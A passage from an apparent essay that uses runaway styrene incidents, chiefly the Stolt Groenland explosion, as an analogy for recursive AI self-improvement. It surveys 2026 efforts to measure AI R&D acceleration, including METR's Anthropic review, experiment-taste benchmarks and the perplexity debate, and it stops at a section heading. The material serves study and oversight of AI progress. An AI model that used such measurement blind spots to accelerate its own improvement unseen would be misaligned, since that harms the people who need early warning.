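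The trouble began when polymer built up on the tank's roof. The factory had last cleaned the tank in 2015, and by late 2019 hanging lumps of polymer had jammed a floating pipe that returned cooled styrene to the surface. Cold styrene is denser than warm styrene, so it had sunk through the tank and mixed the contents. The company replaced the pipe with one that delivered the cooled styrene 30 centimetres above the bottom, close to where the pump took it out again. The refrigeration then mostly cooled liquid that was already cold. The staff also ran the refrigeration only during the day.

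The tank had a single thermometer, 70 centimetres above the bottom. After the change it read lower than before, about 17 °C in the days before the accident. The High-Power Committee estimates that the top was between 35 and 42 °C. At 2 a.m. on 7 May the thermometer still read 17.3 °C. A camera recorded vapour escaping at 2:42, but the reading did not begin to climb rapidly until 3:02. The two clocks may have been 12 minutes apart.

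The factory had not added TBC to the tank since at least February 2019, because new styrene normally arrived with inhibitor in it and left quickly. In March the company sent its last 48 kilograms to two other tanks. It ordered more in April, but the lockdown delayed the delivery. The 48 kilograms would have raised the level in the leaking tank by about 25 ppm, but only if staff could have mixed it in. At its rated speed, the pump would have needed about 75 hours to circulate a full tank once. Short-stopping the reaction would have required nearly two tonnes of chemical.

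The committee concludes that TBC near the top had fallen to about 4 ppm while samples from the bottom still showed 15. The measurements provide little support for the 4 ppm figure. Staff sampled the top only once during the lockdown, on 25 April, and that day's log lists two TBC results, both 15 ppm. The log doesn't show which part of the tank either result came from, and the level could have fallen later. Still, the inhibitor may have been failing for some reason other than a shortage of TBC, such as heat or too little oxygen, which nobody was measuring.

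The polymer content gave a much clearer warning. It was 16 ppm on 1 April and 45 ppm a week later. On 25 April it was 48 ppm at the bottom and 252 ppm at the top, and by 2 May it had reached 437 ppm in the regular samples. Management saw polymer as a product quality issue, with an internal limit of 1,000 ppm, and did nothing in the twelve days between the top sample and the leak. India Environment Portal's *Report on LG Polymer styrene gas leak* (2020), which summarises a separate official investigation, also concludes that polymer content gives a better early warning than the TBC level. Polymer content shows whether the protection implied by the TBC level is actually working.

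Poor mixing can't be the whole explanation, because a newer tank beside the leaking one was also badly mixed but remained stable throughout the accident. The newer tank was 10 °C at the bottom and 31 °C at the top. The leaking tank was probably hotter at the top, and it was about fifty years old, with no lining to prevent rust. The committee suspects that rust and fallen lumps of polymer helped start the reaction, but it had not yet been able to have the inside of the tank examined.

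### When the cooling stops

An inhibitor reduces the heat that a tank's contents produce, and cooling removes the rest. Some processes rely on cooling alone. T2 Laboratories, a small company in Florida, made a petrol additive by reacting molten sodium with an organic liquid in a 9,300-litre reactor. The reaction needed heating to start and then produced its own heat. Water in a jacket around the reactor removed this heat by boiling.

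On 19 December 2007, a reactor's cooling failed at T2 Laboratories. At 1:23 p.m. an operator had a colleague phone the owners to report the problem. The reactor exploded ten minutes later, killing four people and injuring 32. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) concludes that insufficient cooling was the only credible cause. A single stuck valve or blocked pipe could have stopped the cooling water, and the operator had no backup supply immediately available.

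The Board's tests also show why the staff had so little time. The operators normally started cooling at about 182 °C. Above 199 °C, only about 17 °C higher, the sodium also began to react with the solvent. In a sealed test cell, this second reaction raised the temperature at 1,300 °C a minute. No relief device at the reactor's pressure setting was likely to contain it.

T2 had seen signs of the danger before the explosion. The first batch, in 2004, got unexpectedly hot at one step, so the company added cooling there. The fifth batch ran away and the tenth overheated. T2 later made its batches a third larger, so more heat had to be removed from the same reactor. The 175th batch exploded. The successful batches before it had shown that the process was safe while the cooling worked, but the reaction itself was still as dangerous as ever.

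### When unreacted material builds up

Slowing a reaction can increase the damage it does later if people keep adding raw material. Chemists often control a polymerisation by pumping in the monomer gradually, so that each portion reacts before much more arrives and the cooling system has to remove only a little heat at a time. If the monomer reacts more slowly than it is pumped in, perhaps because the reactor is too cold or still contains inhibitor, unreacted monomer builds up.

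The danger grows with the amount of unreacted styrene that accumulates. If a tenth of the reactor's contents is unreacted styrene, a sudden reaction can raise the temperature by about 28 °C, a tenth of the full 280 °C. If half is unreacted, the rise can be about 140 °C. The thermometer may show the same temperature in both cases until the reaction starts.

A 2006 explosion at the Synthron factory in North Carolina shows the danger of a large amount of unreacted monomer, although the monomer built up there because of how an operator fed the reactor, not because of an inhibitor. According to Melhem, the factory had enlarged a recipe for an acrylic polymer. The operator heated part of the monomer in the reactor and then pumped in all the rest at once. The reaction produced heat faster than the condenser could remove it. Another operator went back into the building to turn on emergency cooling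 water, and less than 30 seconds after he left, the building exploded, killing one person.

All the monomer in a storage tank starts out unreacted, and an inhibitor keeps it that way. A failure after a year can therefore release nearly as much heat as a failure on the first day.

### Restraints that the process uses up

None of these failures depends on styrene in particular. Each has a more general form that could apply to any process that speeds itself up:

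| In a chemical tank | In any feedback loop |
|---|---|
| The inhibitor runs out unseen | A restraint weakens while the quantity people watch stays the same |
| Heat speeds up its use | The faster the process goes, the faster it wears down the restraint |
| Oxygen is missing | The restraint needs a second condition that nobody is maintaining |
| Mixing is incomplete | Part of the process is out of reach and can set off the rest |
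| The liquid thickens before the dose | Growth makes the remedy harder to apply |
| Cooling fails | Safety depends on something that must never stop working |
| Unreacted monomer accumulates | The means for rapid growth build up while growth is slow |

The first two apply mainly to damping that the process consumes, such as TBC or a short stop. Other kinds of damping last as long as people leave them in place. A small tank, for example, loses heat well however long the styrene stays in it. The reaction does not use up refrigeration either, but refrigeration needs power and maintenance. Rowe, Nolan and Starkie's *The Control of Runaway Polymerisation Reactions by Inhibition Techniques* lists several alternatives to inhibition, including containing the pressure, venting the reactor and designing the process so that it cannot run away.

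The distinction matters most when the process is accelerating. Suppose that a restraint has a stock S, that the process now consumes u of it per day, and that consumption grows by a proportion g each day. Adding up the consumption until the stock is gone gives

time until it runs out = (1/g) × ln(1 + gS/u)

A stock that would last 30 days at a constant rate of use lasts only 18 if use grows by 5% a day. Doubling the stock extends this to 28 days, and multiplying it by ten extends it to 55, rather than the 300 it would last at constant use. Adding more of a restraint that gets used up therefore works poorly against a process that is already accelerating. Reducing the growth rate, g, makes the same stock last longer, and in a styrene tank this means keeping the liquid cool.

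Damping that the process cannot use up can still be too weak. For example, a hot reaction can produce heat faster than it escapes through a tank's walls. An operator needs to know how much spare capacity the cooling has. For the inhibitor, the operator needs to know how much is left, how fast it is disappearing, and by what date the styrene will be gone from the tank.

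## Two styrene cargoes and the value of early warning

In August 2019 two chemical tankers, the *Stolt Focus* and the *Stolt Groenland*, loaded styrene from the same shore tank in Houston a few days apart, and it overheated on both ships. Somebody noticed on the *Stolt Focus*, and the crew stopped the reaction but ruined the styrene in four tanks. Nobody noticed on the *Stolt Groenland*, and a tank exploded in the South Korean port of Ulsan on 28 September. According to premise 4, people can recognise the slow stage while it lasts. The two voyages show that they also need a way to act and need to tell others who face the same danger, and that any one of these three can be missing when the other two are in place.

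### The same styrene at two temperatures

The *Stolt Groenland* carried 5,245 tonnes of styrene in tanks 6P, 6C and 9S. According to MAIB's *Report on the investigation of the cargo tank explosion and fire* (2021), a surveyor poured 11.4 litres of liquid TBC into each tank before loading, with a target of 17 ppm. The styrene was about 17 °C when loading finished. By 30 August it had warmed to about 31 °C in 6P and 6C, but to 37 °C in 9S.

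The extra heat came from the port tank in the same row, which held an ingredient of nylon that the crew kept at roughly 45 to 55 °C. The heat passed through the centre tank, 9C, into 9S on the starboard side. The stowage plan followed the rule against putting styrene next to heated cargo, because nobody was heating 9C. But the liquid in 9C had reached 44 °C by 30 August. Shell's handling instructions, which the ship's cargo orders cited, allowed no more than 35 °C in a neighbouring tank. The planning software checked which tanks were adjacent but could not calculate how heat would pass through one tank into another.

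A difference of six degrees had a large effect on the inhibitor. According to the industry's figures, styrene loses about 1 ppm of TBC a week at 30 °C, so 17 ppm would fall to between 8 and 9 ppm after 60 days. Sixty days after loading, a laboratory reported 8 ppm in 6C and 7 ppm in 6P. Interpolating between the industry's figures for 30 and 40 °C gives a loss of about 1 ppm every two and a half days at 37 °C. At that rate, the TBC in 9S would have fallen from 17 ppm to 4 ppm, the level at which it stops working, in about a month. The styrene in 9S was above 37 °C for the last 29 days before the explosion.

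### What the thermometer showed

The ship's data recorder survived the fire and held hourly temperatures for every cargo tank. The table gives the readings at midday UTC, which is 9 p.m. in Japan and Korea. The estimated time left is 10 °C divided by the previous day's rise, the formula for an uncooled tank. These estimates are this report's own, not MAIB's.

| September | 9S | Rise in a day | Estimated time left | Actual time left | Neighbouring tank 10S |
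|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 38.4 °C | 0.5 °C | 20 days | 6.6 days | 37.9 °C |
| 22 | 39.4 °C | 1.0 °C | 10 days | 5.6 days | 38.1 °C |
| 23 | 41.8 °C | 2.4 °C | 4.2 days | 4.6 days | 38.6 °C |
| 24 | 44.9 °C | 3.1 °C | 3.2 days | 3.6 days | 39.3 °C |
| 25 | 48.9 °C | 4.0 °C | 2.5 days | 2.6 days | 40.1 °C |
| 26 | 54.5 °C | 5.6 °C | 1.8 days | 1.6 days | 40.7 °C |
| 27 | 66.7 °C | 12.2 °C | 0.8 days | 0.6 days | 41.6 °C |

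From 23 September, the formula was never wrong by more than ten hours. Some of this accuracy is luck, because two errors nearly cancel. The past day's rise understates the current rate of an accelerating reaction, which makes the estimate about half a day too long. But 12 °C would fit this tank's readings better than 10 °C, and using 10 °C makes the estimate too short.

The formula did much worse on the first two days, when its estimates were two to three times the actual time left. This was partly because escaping heat kept the temperature rise small. The inhibitor may also have still been weakening, which would have sped up the reaction later. Two days earlier, on 19 September, 9S was slightly cooler than on the 18th, so the formula would have given no warning.

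The temperature itself gave a much earlier warning than its rate of rise. Shell wanted to be told immediately if any styrene exceeded 30 °C, and MAIB thinks 9S probably did so before the ship left Houston on 17 August, six weeks before the explosion. But 6P and 6C also exceeded 30 °C, and neither ran away. An alarm at that level would not have been entirely false for those two tanks, since their TBC fell below the recommended 10 ppm. Shell also wanted to be told if styrene warmed by more than 2 °C in 24 hours, or by 1 °C a day for three days. The midday readings met the first condition on 23 September and the second on the 24th.

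A watchful crew might still have explained away the first signs. On 18 September they had turned up the heating on the port side to prepare for unloading, and other starboard tanks were warming slightly too. Comparing 9S with 10S, the next tank aft, helps to separate the effect of this heating from self-heating in 9S. 10S held a different liquid but also lay across the ship from a heated tank. On 20 September 9S was 0.2 °C warmer than 10S. The gap was 0.5 °C the next day, then 1.3 °C, then 3.2 °C, growing about two and a half times each day. By the 22nd, the crew could have suspected self-heating by comparing the two readings. More money and chips can also speed up AI research, and there is no obvious equivalent of 10S for separating their effect from that of AI improving itself.

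### Why nobody looked

The crew could have seen the rise with the equipment already on board. Each tank had temperature sensors at two levels, and a computer displayed the readings in the cargo control room and on the bridge. The officers could have set a temperature alarm for each tank, but set none for the styrene. The company's procedures required them to monitor unheated cargoes for signs of polymerisation, but did not require a written record. MAIB concludes that the crew did not monitor these temperatures at all.

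The officers regarded styrene as fairly harmless once it contained an inhibitor, and none of them had ever had trouble with it. They monitored the heated cargoes, mainly to protect their quality. In Ulsan a cargo surveyor noticed that the liquid in 9C had reached 48.8 °C, but he did not tell the chief officer because it was within the charterer's limit of 50 °C. That limit was meant to protect the cargo in 9C, not the styrene in the next tank. The chief officer handed over to a replacement on 26 September, during unloading, when 9S was already above 50 °C.

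Inspections had not revealed the problem either. The day before the styrene loading began, an inspector checked whether the officers knew the requirements for inhibited cargoes and recorded no deficiencies. The first alarm anyone noticed sounded about five minutes before the explosion. It was for the liquid level in 9S, which rose because styrene expands as it heats.

### What the crew could have done

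An earlier alarm would not have been enough by itself. Under the styrene's inhibitor certificate, the crew were supposed to monitor the inhibitor and polymer content if the cargo got warmer than 29.4 °C, and add more inhibitor as needed. But they could not test for either substance, and they had no spare inhibitor (TBC) on board and no equipment to mix it into a full tank. MAIB concludes that the instructions were not workable at sea, where a crew can do little more than cool the outside of a tank, flood it with water or ask chemists ashore for advice. According to an industry safety guide, dumping the cargo overboard may be the only option if the temperature is rising rapidly.

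MAIB also says that close monitoring and keeping to the temperature limit would together have prevented the accident. The two conclusions are compatible if the warning came early enough for people ashore to help. In Houston the ship was still at a terminal with access to inhibitor and a laboratory. Even on 23 September, with 4.6 days left, it was anchored off Kobe, Japan, unloading other chemicals into barges.

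Cooling would also have been easier at the beginning. Warming the 1,785 tonnes of styrene in 9S by one degree a day takes about 36 kilowatts, and the crew would have had to remove about that much extra heat to stop the temperature rise on 22 September. They would have had to remove 86 kilowatts on the 23rd and more than 400 on the 27th. The required cooling grew at least twelvefold in five days, which illustrates premise 3.

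Early action worked on another ship. After the explosion, MAIB asked the industry for similar cases and received one reply, about a tank of styrene from Houston that had reached 37 °C. Running water over the deck cooled it. The receiving terminal in China rejected the cargo because it contained too much polymer, but then supplied inhibitor, and a specialist contractor eventually made the styrene saleable again.

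### The rescue on the *Stolt Focus*

The *Stolt Focus* loaded 4,900 tonnes of styrene on 3 and 4 August and reached Kobe on 13 September. At about that time, several tanks were found to be getting hotter. The crew tried to cool them but failed. MAIB's *Interim report on the investigation of the explosion and fire* (2019) adds that injecting more inhibitor also failed. After consulting chemists, the crew spread the styrene among four tanks and mixed it with seawater, which stopped the reaction.

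The problem was noticed before the runaway, early enough to save the ship but too late to save the cargo. The remedy left four tanks of a mixture too thick to pump, and in November the ship's operator, Stolt Tankers, was still trying to dispose of it. The company wanted to thin the mixture with a petroleum solvent in port in Malaysia, but the authorities there refused. It then proposed to thin the mixture in international waters and add a short stop so that a plant ashore could burn it. The Cayman Islands, where the ship was registered, agreed subject to conditions.

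The two voyages are an imperfect comparison. The styrene on the *Stolt Focus* had a higher initial target of 21 ppm of TBC, although its certificate listed the same 60 to 90 days of protection. MAIB could not find out how hot the styrene became, what heated it or how the crew noticed, because Stolt Tankers declined to say. The tanks on the *Stolt Groenland* are easier to compare with each other because they received the same styrene and the same dose of inhibitor.

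### Too little inhibitor or too little oxygen

The investigators and their laboratory disagreed about what had failed in 9S. MAIB thinks it highly likely that the heat had made the TBC ineffective, probably before the ship reached Ulsan. The laboratory, LPD Lab Services, examined a lump of plastic from the *Bow Dalian*, a tanker moored alongside, and the overalls of a crewman who had been on its deck while vapour was escaping. It found no TBC in the plastic, as expected after a runaway, but found some in the stains on the overalls. LPD concluded that the styrene had still contained TBC and that the more likely cause was too little dissolved oxygen, without which TBC does not work.

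The overalls are weak evidence for how much TBC the tank contained. LPD did not measure the amount, and it had to assume that the stains dated from the time of the runaway. Styrene also evaporates much faster than TBC, so a drying stain could have a higher TBC concentration than the original liquid. But nobody measured the oxygen in 9S, and the terminal had loaded the styrene under air, which makes an oxygen shortage less likely at the start. Both explanations may be partly right, because MAIB notes that heat and a low TBC level would have increased the loss of oxygen.

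The disagreement matters for early warning because, if LPD is right, a crew with a TBC test kit might have found plenty of inhibitor and stopped worrying. The temperature would have revealed the danger under either explanation, since it responds to the reaction itself and not to one of the things holding it back. The failed injection on the *Stolt Focus* could also have resulted from missing oxygen, poor mixing or too small a dose, and the published account does not settle which.

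### Who else needed to know

The crew of the *Stolt Groenland* could have learned of the danger from trouble on another ship, even without checking the temperature of their own cargo. That trouble occurred about two weeks before the explosion, on the *Stolt Focus*, which Stolt Tankers also operated. The company did not warn the masters of its other ships, and it did not tell the Cayman Islands registry until 20 November. Someone in its emergency team did make the connection during the fire, since the team recorded in its log that the two ships had used the same loading terminal. The company then e-mailed its fleet to check any styrene on board.

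MAIB concludes that the company missed a chance to avoid the explosion by staying silent. A message in mid-September, when 9S was still near 37 °C, would have given the crew a reason to check a cargo they thought harmless. An AI company that found early signs of a runaway in its own research could likewise leave its competitors unaware, even if they were using similar methods.

Stolt Tankers now requires ships to report cargo temperatures to shore three times a week, and it has revised its rules for setting alarms. Such reports would quickly reveal styrene sitting at 37 °C. They would be less reliable for catching a sudden rise, because a three-day gap between reports could have taken up most of the 4.6 days that remained on 23 September.

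The company was less willing to share the lessons with others. When investigators asked about the *Stolt Focus*, it refused to give details because it did not consider the event a marine accident or incident. The investigators then recommended that it share what it had learned with INTERTANKO, an association of tanker owners. The company rejected this too, according to MAIB's *Annual Report 2021* (2022). It considered the investigators' report sufficient on the *Stolt Focus*, and it said that predicting heat flow between tanks was too complex for its existing software or the software under development. In its public response to the accident report, quoted in Riviera's *Stolt Groenland report cites heated cargo tanks among causes*, the company had earlier said it was improving its software to predict this heat flow better.

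The instructions for crews have also been slow to change. The investigators wanted the international rules to require that inhibitor certificates list emergency actions a crew can carry out. MAIB's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) shows that in March 2025, more than five years after the explosion, the Cayman Islands registry still had no date for proposing the change.

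## Measuring whether AI progress has begun to feed on itself

In the last week before tank 9S exploded, its sensors recorded the runaway, and the crew could compare the readings with those from the tank next to it. Premise 4, that people can recognise the slow stage while it lasts, requires similar measurements for AI research. They would need to show how fast AI is improving, how much of that pace is due to AI rather than to people, money and chips, and whether AI's contribution grows with each round of improvement. By late 2026 there was decent evidence about the pace, some about AI's share of it, and very little about whether that contribution grows with each round.

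### An acceleration that AI probably did not cause

General capability scores are the nearest thing to a thermometer for AI progress. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks on one scale to track progress across models and years. It found that the best score on its index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, and METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster that October. Both changes roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Companies were also putting more effort into reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

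AI can't have done much of the research behind the near-doubling in the pace of progress, since Claude was writing only a few per cent of Anthropic's code in early 2025. Anyone who had treated the speed-up as proof of a runaway would have raised a false alarm, because it came from a new way of training models.

### Research speed inside Anthropic

Only the developers have the data needed to separate the causes. METR saw some of it in 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal records of benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

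The estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed comes mainly from Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. Scores since October 2025 have grown 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Possible reasons are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low and that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

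Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration is a judgement, and it thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning because of Anthropic's redactions. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations anyway, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

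Anthropic's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research was close to METR's, but its public report gave a different impression. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. From one of the private indicators, METR calculated that research had accelerated by a factor of 1.97.

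Asking researchers how much AI helps them is easier but less reliable. In May, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey Anthropic had used in an earlier risk report for its small sample, its coarse questions and their framing. People also misjudge their own speed. In a 2025 METR trial, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them by about as much. Those programmers had less experience with AI than Anthropic's engineers have now, and their tools were weaker.

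Counting code avoids this problem, but the amount of code is only loosely related to research progress. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Suppose that coding is half of a researcher's work and that output grows with the square root of the amount of code. Each researcher is then 2.8 times as productive. Experiments also need chips, so suppose that the pace of research is proportional to researchers' productivity raised to the power of 0.55. Research then goes 1.8 times as fast. If AI also writes twice as many lines as a person would for the same job, the speedup drops to 1.5 times.

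### How well AI chooses experiments

A twofold speed-up could come entirely from faster coding, but those gains would level off once coding took almost no time. For the loop to keep accelerating, AI would also have to get better at the rest of research. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured one important part of that, the ability to design experiments and draw the right conclusions from the results, which they call experimental taste.

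The test has eight open-ended problems from AI research, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test acts as the researcher. It describes an experiment in words, and a second AI system writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the results. The second system is Claude Opus 4.8 in every run, so differences in coding skill can't affect the comparison. Each run may use one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, for up to 40 hours of computing within 120 hours of real time.

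Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, to attempt the same problems with the same coding agent. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts tried each problem, and the best attempt became the standard. A model that needs 20 hours of computing to match what the best expert achieved in 40 gets a score of 2.

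The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts did. Among leading models, the score has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. The recent trend covers less than a year, and the interval for the doubling time is 1.7 to 5 months.

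Another measure from the same runs shows no acceleration. The quality of a model's final result, regardless of how much computing it used, has doubled steadily, every 14.6 months. The two measures can differ this much because progress within a run often slows towards the end. If an expert's last 20 hours raised the result by only 5%, a model that was 5% better at every stage would need half the computing to match it. Whether AI's research taste is improving faster and faster therefore depends partly on whether the scarce resource is computing time or good results.

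TasteVal doesn't measure how fast AI can carry out a whole project, because the coding agent was fixed. Jaffe and Sherburn also supplied the problems, choosing ones with quick feedback and easily checked results. Other tests suggest that AI is weaker at deciding what to work on. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to pick the better of two AI safety proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' verdicts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% for guessing.

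*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models predicted broad directions about as well as human research communities did, but they were much worse at predicting concrete approaches. A good idea that nobody else thought of would score poorly on this test, because proposals are scored by how well they match later published work.

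Results like these can change forecasts substantially. The AI Futures Project's model of AI progress includes research taste as an input. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the model, the chance that improving taste alone would produce a runaway rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the substitution naive because it assumes that the trend continues and that eight small problems represent research at the leading companies.

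### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI has proposed a measure that is closer to the model itself. In the first and largest stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, or word fragment, in a huge collection of text. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text it has not seen. If the model gives the token that actually comes next a probability q, then

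loss = the average of −ln q over all tokens

perplexity = e^loss

Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, the same as a random guess between two equally likely options.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that perplexity tracks the main source of AI progress, because most other techniques merely harness the intelligence that a model gains from learning to predict. OpenAI uses its own internal code as the test text (KIberblick, *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, 2026). According to the Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 (a perplexity of 2.7), and models began to solve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1).

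Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. His main objection is that it leaves out everything a model learns later, through reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces his comparison of loss with Anthropic's capability index:

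| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose 22 points while the loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 has the best loss in the table but scores lower than o1 and o3. A self-improvement loop that ran mainly through reinforcement learning could therefore speed up without showing up in the loss. Similarly, the thermometer near the bottom of the tank at Visakhapatnam stayed at 17 °C while the styrene at the top got hot.

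Kaplan also objects that companies can shift the measured loss by changing how they train a model or format the test. If they agreed to limit loss, he adds, they would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Each company tests on its own private code, so outsiders can compare how fast the loss curves fall but not their values. Kaplan would combine several measures, including one of how much AI speeds up AI research.

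A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also doubts that perplexity is exactly the right metric for pacing AI. He still prefers it to counting computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. Those efficiency gains would lower a model's loss but would not show up in a count of chips.

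### What a stretch of curve can prove

Even perfect measurements would not settle whether a runaway had begun. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that whether growth heads for a vertical asymptote depends on the whole future of the curve, and we can only ever measure part of it. A loop that looks explosive today might slow down after another thousandfold improvement, and one that looks weak might speed up later. Ruling out either possibility requires assuming a shape for the curve, such as dA/dt = kA^p with a constant p. Ord still counts a measured p above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, but he would also look at how p is changing and how much shorter the loop could get.

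Noise makes this worse near the threshold. If two loops with p = 1.05 and p = 0.95 start out growing at the same rate, A must double ten times, a thousandfold improvement, before the first grows twice as fast as the second. Starting at today's pace, that would take about six years. METR's confidence interval for the speed-up at Anthropic, 1.5 to 2.8, is so wide that a difference of that size could go undetected.

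The choice of scale can also change the apparent shape of the curve. Chess Elo ratings, for example, are logarithms of playing strength. If a program gains 100 points every year, it is correct to say both that its rating rises linearly and that its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by a factor of about 1.8 a year. Similarly, "twice as fast" on a capability index means twice as many points a year, but nobody knows whether a point near the top represents as much real ability as one lower down.

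Taking logarithms does not affect whether a curve has an asymptote, because if a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm. Other changes of scale can. If a system improves from one failure in 100 tasks to one in 1,000, and then to none, the average number of tasks between failures goes from 100 to 1,000 to infinity, while the success rate only goes from 99% to 100%. Ord thinks METR's time horizon is somewhat like the number of tasks between failures. It could reach infinity once AI had mastered the kinds of task in the test, even if AI still lacked important skills that the test does not cover.

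### Reporting the length of the loop

Ord suggests that leading companies report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. If generation times shrink while each generation brings the same proportional gain, growth is accelerating. For example, if each generation multiplies A by 1.5, A grows 2.25-fold in a year with a generation every six months, and 3.4-fold with one every four months.

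A company could work out the time between generations from the dates of its training runs, without any agreed scale of intelligence. These times would also show whether the loop was approaching a minimum length, at which point Ord expects the acceleration to end. The doubling time of A is easier to estimate from outside the company, but it can't replace them. It can keep falling because each generation brings larger gains, even if the generations are no closer together.

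Generation time would not show how much of the research was done by AI rather than people, so it would need to be paired with a measure that does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures for the public: the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic has published a snapshot of its own results on all three. If several companies reported both their generation time and the share of their research done by AI, outsiders could begin to see whether the loop was getting shorter as AI took over more of the work.

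### Experiments on the returns ratio

Existing estimates of the returns ratio, r, fall on both sides of the threshold, largely because they rest on poor proxies. Ho and Whitfill, for example, used counts of published papers for some of their estimates. For another, they had to guess what share of its research budget OpenAI spends on chips rather than staff. They argue that experiments would now teach more than further modelling, and they propose several:

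- Give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much each group improves the software. If groups with few chips do nearly as well, a shortage of chips is less likely to stop a runaway.
- Test whether improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones. If they do, AI researchers could learn a lot without many large experiments.
- Retrain models with old and new data and algorithms to find out how much progress came from the data. If most of it did, a runaway driven by software alone is less likely.

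Assigning budgets at random is the most direct of these methods, because researchers and chips have historically increased together, which makes their effects hard to separate. But an experiment on today's researchers would cover only a narrow range of conditions, while automation could multiply research labour many thousands of times. Tests at the scale of the largest models would also need the computing power to train one. Few organisations have that much, so the companies already doing this research are best placed to find out whether it could run away.

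### Who would notice, and how soon

Staff inside an AI company can see unreleased models, training records and the work that AI agents do each day, while people outside see mostly what the company sells. In 2026, Anthropic's unreleased models made it hard to argue that ability had jumped once with no change in the underlying pace. Someone looking only at its public models could still make that argument, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The apparent acceleration surprised even well-informed people. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

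The findings were also slow to become public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review on 5 November, sixteen weeks after 15 July and more than a year after the scores began to rise faster.

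The equation dA/dt = kA^p shows how much such delays could matter. If p were 1.5 and the loop started from today's pace, at which software efficiency triples each year, growth would reach its asymptote in about 22 months. An insider who waited for the growth rate to double would notice halfway there, after 11 months. Outsiders who heard sixteen weeks later would have about seven months left to decide and act. With p = 1.05, the doubling would take nine years, which leaves plenty of time but gives almost no signal in the first few years. These illustrative figures leave out the acceleration from handing more of the research to AI, which may be most of what METR measured.

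Outside evaluators can shorten the delay, and Anthropic plans to give several organisations the kind of access that its own risk assessors have. Publishing their findings is harder, because a detailed account of why one company's research had sped up could show its rivals how to do the same. Measuring the temperature of a ship's cargo carries no similar risk, since it does not heat the cargo. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", and Pachocki acknowledged that releasing OpenAI's loss figures would help competitors see where the company stood.

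## Training delays, waiting periods and capability limits for AI

AI companies began to slow parts of their research in late 2026, without waiting for better measurements of the loop. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model and introduce a short waiting period for new models, and OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. Premise 5 requires damping to last and to reach the whole process, but the measures already in force cover one company and leave most of its research running. The broader proposals need governments to adopt them.

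### Measures in force and proposals

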